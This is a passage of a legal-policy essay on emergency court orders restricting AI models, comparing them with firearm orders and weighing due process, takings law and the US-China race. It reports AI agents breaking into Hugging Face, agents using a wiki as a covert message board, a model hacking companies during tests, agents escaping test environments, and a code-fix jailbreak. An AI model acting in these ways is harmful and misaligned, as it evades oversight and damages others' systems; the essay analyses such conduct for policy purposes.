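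The time limit on the gun ban helped the government in *Rahimi*, because the majority compared the ban to old laws that made a threatening person post a bond for a limited period. But the federal law applied only after notice and a chance to take part in a hearing, so the Court did not decide whether an emergency order without a hearing could justify the same ban. The case also concerned the right to bear arms, and the Court judges limits on that right by comparing them with historical gun laws. A judge could borrow the Court's insistence on an individual finding of danger, but *Rahimi* does not establish that the government may take away a dangerous person's access to a means of speech.

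### When the hearing can come later

The Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much process is due by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on written evidence and offered him a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

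- how important the benefits were to him
- how likely the existing procedure was to make a mistake, and how much a better one would help
- what the extra procedure would cost the public.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court decided that a hearing after Eldridge's disability benefits were cut off was enough, partly because medical reports are fairly reliable and partly because he would get back pay if he won.

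For an AI model, each factor changes over time. On the first night, officials may have to stop an attack before anyone can organise a hearing. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has allowed the seizure of diseased food without one, and they expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. Two weeks later, the emergency justification is much weaker and the developer's losses are larger. The risk of a mistake may also be high, because a claim about a new jailbreak is less reliable than a routine medical report. A wrongly restricted developer also can't count on compensation for lost sales comparable to back pay.

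A short order still needs a prompt hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that officials could act before a hearing because they had a laboratory result. But it held that the suspension violated due process because New York had not guaranteed a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was to blame. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and never led to a hearing.

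To claim a denial of due process, a company must also have a protected interest at stake. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise such an interest in a model that does not exist yet, although a developer that has already spent heavily on one might argue otherwise. They suggest that any licence should expire unless renewed, so that the developer never gains a permanent right to sell the model. This would not help with models already on sale without a licence.

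Even a prompt hearing would not resolve a developer's complaint that it had been singled out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court held that she could sue if the difference had no rational basis. Mark and Scher think a developer would rarely win with this argument. Anthropic would probably have lost, because a report about only Fable 5 gave officials a rational reason to start with that model. The argument would be stronger if officials later learned of the same fault in a rival's model and did nothing.

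### Thirty-two months without building

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts sometimes apply this to a regulation that leaves an owner with no profitable use of the property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a permanent ban on building on beachfront land was a taking for this reason, unless the state's existing property law already prohibited the building.

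In the early 1980s, a regional agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake from polluted runoff. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

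The majority considered the whole life of the property, not just the 32 months. The land would regain its value when the ban ended, so the owners had not lost everything. The majority also worried about making payment automatic, because governments often impose short delays, such as closing a restaurant that breaks health rules. If governments had to pay for every delay, planners might rush their decisions. The owners could still have asked a court to weigh their losses, their reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority also said that a ban of more than a year deserves special suspicion.

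A restriction of a few weeks on an AI model would therefore be very unlikely to count as an automatic taking. But a model does not recover its value the way land does. If a better model usually replaces it within a year, a three-month order uses up a quarter of its commercial life, and customers who have moved to a competitor may not come back. Mark and Scher do not analyze property claims, except to warn that the government might owe compensation for the money a developer has already invested. The developer's claim would also be weaker because the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of commercial goods should expect new rules that could make those goods worthless.

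A developer that wins a property claim usually receives compensation, but the restriction stays in place. A developer that mainly wants its model back would do better with a speech or due process claim.

A time limit does not help a developer if the order makes it reveal its secrets. xAI made this kind of property claim in its California case, arguing that publishing a summary of its training data would destroy trade secrets. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* reports that Judge Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found xAI's argument too general. A developer that described its secrets more precisely might do better. At a hearing on a restriction, the judge could receive test results and model details under seal, so the developer could defend itself without revealing them to competitors.

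## Where the comparison with dangerous people fails

Firearm orders and psychiatric holds are designed for one person in a crisis that may pass. An AI model does not have crises, it can exist in thousands of copies, and other models can usually do much the same things. Some of these differences weaken the case for a temporary order, but others strengthen it or only change what the order should contain.

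### A flaw does not pass with time

A man who threatens to shoot himself tonight may feel differently in a month, so taking his gun for a month can save his life even if nobody treats him. A model's weights stay the same until its developer changes them, so if an order takes a model offline for three weeks and nobody works on it, it returns with the same flaw. One of the main reasons for temporary orders against people therefore doesn't apply to models, and an order against a model has to require a test or a repair.

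The danger can fall even if the model stays the same. If a model is dangerous because it can find holes in hospital software, it becomes less dangerous as hospitals fix those holes. A short delay could give hospitals time to fix them, provided they can use the model before the public does.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument about the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, and the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. A three-week order is too short for that kind of research, though it may be long enough to test one model and repair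 a known fault.

### One body and many copies

When police take a man's guns, they remove most of the danger he poses. But a model can run in many places at once, and every copy has the same flaws. About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Copies of a model can therefore do harm faster than one person could, which strengthens the case for acting early, especially before anyone outside the company has its weights.

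Copying a model also helps investigators. Engineers can run a suspect model thousands of times on an isolated computer, change one word of a prompt, and repeat the test after a repair. A psychiatrist has to judge a patient from a few interviews and can't repeat a past situation to see whether the patient would make the same threat. Although tests can mislead, the evidence should improve quickly, so a judge can reasonably insist that a restriction order be short.

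### No record of catastrophes

Researchers could trace thousands of people who had received firearm orders and count the suicides among them. They can't do the same for AI catastrophes because none has happened. Suppose 100 frontier models had each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. If they all carried the same risk, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3% per model per year. A 2% risk would be intolerable but still consistent with the record. New models are also more capable than old ones, so even the 3% limit may not hold for them.

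This seriously weakens the case for any order that depends on a forecast of catastrophe. It matters less for an order based on smaller incidents, which are no longer rare. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a covert message board, that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Officials could use reports like these to estimate how often a certain kind of agent breaks into other people's systems, but not how often a break-in would lead to disaster.

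Current law does little to collect such evidence. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. Even a qualifying report has to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If developers had to report near misses and submit the logs, judges might eventually have evidence about dangerous models comparable to what they have about dangerous people.

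### Liberty, revenue and other people's work

A psychiatric hold locks someone up, whereas an order against a model costs a company sales. If the order turned out to be unfounded, a government could compensate the company for three weeks of lost revenue. This strengthens the case for a temporary order, since a legislature can accept weaker evidence when a mistake does less harm.

The difference is smaller if the model has many users. An order against a violent man restricts mainly him, but withdrawing a popular model takes a tool away from millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of their losses may be impossible to repair, for example if a hospital without the model misses a security hole. They also have no part in a hearing between the government and the developer. The judge should let a few of them give evidence, as the EU's Digital Services Act allows, and prefer a restriction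 that leaves harmless uses alone.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A man with a rifle can kill dozens of people. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, and he doesn't say how likely it is. But even a small chance of a loss that large can justify a restriction, as the threshold calculation showed.

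The risk of irreversible harm makes the case for delay even stronger, especially before a developer publishes a model's weights. Barnett classifies developing and releasing catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, but he lists AI companies' influence over governments among the problems a state could reverse.

His argument also shows a limit of temporary orders. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe, allowing the public to use it again after 21 days would make no sense. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, because containing one afterwards means monitoring every small group of chips that could run it. A temporary order suits a model that might be dangerous, but once officials have confirmed a catastrophic danger that nobody can repair, they need a law that allows a lasting restriction.

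### Rivals that keep working

A judge who disarms one man does not make his neighbour more dangerous, but when a government withdraws one company's model, customers and criminals move to its competitors within hours. Withdrawing the model therefore prevents less harm, and it may shift business from a developer that reported its faults to one that hides them.

How much this matters depends on whether the competitors' systems pose the same danger. If one company's agents keep breaking out of their test environment and its competitors' agents do not, customers can switch to a safer product, which makes the order less of a burden on them without making it less useful. If every leading model can write the same malicious code, customers can still switch, but the order is nearly useless because criminals can switch too.

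The June order against Anthropic looks more like the second case, since eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. Officials could have tested every comparable model and restricted all those that failed. An industry-wide order would prevent most substitution within the country, but it is a much bigger step because it would leave hospitals and businesses with no comparable model to switch to.

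A voluntary pause by one company, like an order against one company, leaves its competitors free to continue. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he therefore wants a waiver. A government order would avoid the problem because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

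Critics doubt that either the companies or the government should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects to the proposed regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules. Both objections have some force against permanent speed limits, but less against an order that expires in a few weeks unless a judge renews it, since neither a market leader nor an official could extend it alone.

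### The race with China

An American order cannot bind companies in China. If the United States halts work on models that might escape human control and Chinese companies continue, the world will face the same danger a few months later, from developers that American courts and inspectors can't reach. The United States will also have given up some of its lead, including advanced models it might have used to defend itself. If AI is helping to build its own successors by then, a small Chinese lead could grow quickly, and the United States might never make up the weeks it lost.

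Even people who want to slow down accept much of this argument. LawAI agrees that if only the United States paused, the risk might come from Chinese models instead. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down at all, because "whoever wins AI wins".

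The New Indian Express describes a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the AI race as a game between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Both players may pause, or both may race. Sometimes both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the outcome that worries Trump, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In the preprint's model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

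If that result holds outside the model, the evidence behind an American order could be useful to the Chinese government. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials could use it to explain what a restricted model had done, since Chinese models may have the same fault. They would need to leave out details that could help an attacker.

### How large the American lead is

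Most estimates in months put Chinese models somewhat more than half a year behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

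Other measurements show China catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to use because a 3% difference in test scores could represent a few weeks of work or a year.

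A short order uses up little of a seven-month lead. The June order lasted 18 days. Even if American AI had made no progress in that time while China advanced at full speed, the United States would have lost less than a tenth of its lead. It lost far less than that because OpenAI and Google kept working. But ten consecutive orders of that length, if they covered the whole industry, would use up six of the seven months.

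The two objections therefore apply to different orders. An order against one company does little harm to the national lead but leaves its rivals selling similar models. An industry-wide order restricts those domestic rivals too, but it does more harm to the country's position in the race with China. Officials can't avoid both problems, so an industry-wide order needs better evidence and a stricter time limit than an order against one company.

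### Whether a delay helps China at all

Chinese companies learn much from American ones, so they might also slow down if the Americans did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not do this.

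The estimate starts from a calculation by IFP, a think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation halves that lead. If American companies held back every new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

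A temporary order that only delays a release is therefore easier to defend against the race argument than one that halts training. But such an order still lets the developer use the model internally, where the Hugging Face break-in began. IFP's estimate of how much China copies from American models is also rough. If Chinese researchers depend on those models less than IFP thinks, delaying a release would give up more of the American lead.

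Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States can slow down and keep its lead because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that speed, the American company would make up for a three-week pause in a little over three weeks.

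If American companies gained ground as quickly as that calculation implies, the gap should have been widening for years, but most measurements show it staying level or shrinking. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies copy American work, which they would continue to do after a pause. The extra computing power may therefore not make up for the lost time. But if copying is what keeps China close, a pause would also give Chinese companies less to copy.

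Parrack also argues that a company that moves a little more slowly and avoids accidents might finish no later. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The argument may hold for OpenAI, but there is no way to test it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that safety rules would shorten the lead too little to matter. It adds that China is willing to trail by a year or two in models and plans to compete by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If so, losing three weeks at the frontier matters even less. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much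 and for how long. Someone who opposes a three-week order on national security grounds ought to be able to answer those questions.

These replies are weakest if AI research is about to speed up sharply. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a three-week pause would give up 30 weeks of progress at the old rate, which is about the whole American lead. But a company would also be most likely to lose control of what it was building during such a speedup. Whether to pause would depend on which danger was larger, and measurements of today's gap can't show that.

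Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they questioned him after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but a judge should ask a developer for evidence about the particular weeks at stake.

### What an agreement would have to offer

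For longer restrictions, the best answer to the race argument would be for China to pause too. Amodei's third step is global coordination, which, according to The New Indian Express, has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime.

LawAI argues that if China expects the United States to hold it back permanently, it has no reason to accept limits on using AI to improve AI, because better algorithms are its only chance of making up for its shortage of chips. LawAI proposes giving China equal access to chips in exchange for a joint slowdown. It compares this to the Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal arsenals. It admits that Chinese AI might then catch up or take the lead, which many people in Washington would consider a defeat.

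Checking compliance would also be difficult. The New Indian Express points out that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Political agreement would be no easier to reach. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

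A temporary order of a few weeks does not need such an agreement, since it would probably end before one could be negotiated, but a year-long halt would need one. The race argument is therefore a good reason to keep orders short, but not to refuse them altogether.

### The model, the company or its managers

In a typical firearm case, one person has the gun, makes the threats and may intend to carry them out. An AI case can involve a model with the ability to cause harm, a user who may intend harm, and a company that controls whether the model runs. This difference mostly affects how an order should be designed, but an order that targets the wrong kind of danger can be pointless.

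A judge does not disarm gun owners just because they can shoot accurately, and ability alone is also a weak basis for restraining one company. TheZvi wrote in *AI #173* that the Fable 5 jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code. The model would find and repair the security flaws, and an attacker could work out from the repairs how to exploit the original program. TheZvi argued that Anthropic could not prevent this without removing much of the model's ability to code. He was too pessimistic, since Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, but it also refused harmless requests more often. When every leading model has the same dangerous skill, any rule about it should apply to all of them.

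An agent's conduct is better evidence than its capability. A witness can swear to what an agent did, and the developer can try to train the behaviour away. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were badly misaligned but not capable enough to do great damage, and he fears the same misalignment in a more capable swarm. An order against OpenAI's agents in July would have been based on what they had done, and their abilities would have helped a judge decide how urgent it was. Amodei also thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure, so the order should lead to tests of similar agents at other companies.

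Intent matters most when the restriction is on a user. Jane Doe's alleged stalker had a target and had made threats, and closing his account did not require finding fault with the model's abilities. A model's intent is much harder to establish. Investigators disagreed about what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do, but a judge would not need to settle this, because either aim could lead to another break-in.

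The company should be the respondent in most orders against a model, because it holds the weights, can carry out the restriction and can pay a fine. The order need not imply wrongdoing, since a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model.

An emergency order against a company should name its managers as separate respondents only if they have hidden an incident or seem likely to defy the order. A court order against a company already binds officers who know about it. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, which may seem a reason to name managers too. In a passage TheZvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. That is a good rule for deciding who pays afterwards, but arguing about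 fault wastes time in an emergency.

### Regulating AI like aircraft

Many of these problems disappear if the government treats a model as a hazardous product. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. According to UA.News, his November essay also calls for companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and for government agencies or licensed organisations to test it.

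Aviation is the better comparison in several ways. A faulty aircraft does not recover with time, and every aircraft built to the same design shares the fault. Any order would naturally be made against the manufacturer. The regulator applies one standard to every manufacturer, which reduces favouritism and substitution. It also employs engineers and collects reports of near misses, so it can build the kind of record of danger that AI lacks.

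An aviation regulator can draw on decades of crashes and an established understanding of how aircraft fail, but nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. If the law demanded that proof, an AI regulator would either refuse every model or accept tests that prove very little. TheZvi doubts that tests and audits would have real consequences unless a law specifies what happens when a model fails them. A licensing agency would also take years to set up, and Amodei himself complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

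Licensing can't replace emergency orders, because licensed products such as the 737 MAX can still turn out to be dangerous. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have emergency powers for this reason. But their orders can last indefinitely. The grounding and the clinical holds stayed in place until officials were satisfied.

The law on dangerous people is most useful as a guide to timing. A judge can act quickly on one side's evidence because a hearing follows and the order has an end date. An AI regulator could work to the same timetable while relying on engineers, tests and common standards, as an aviation regulator does.
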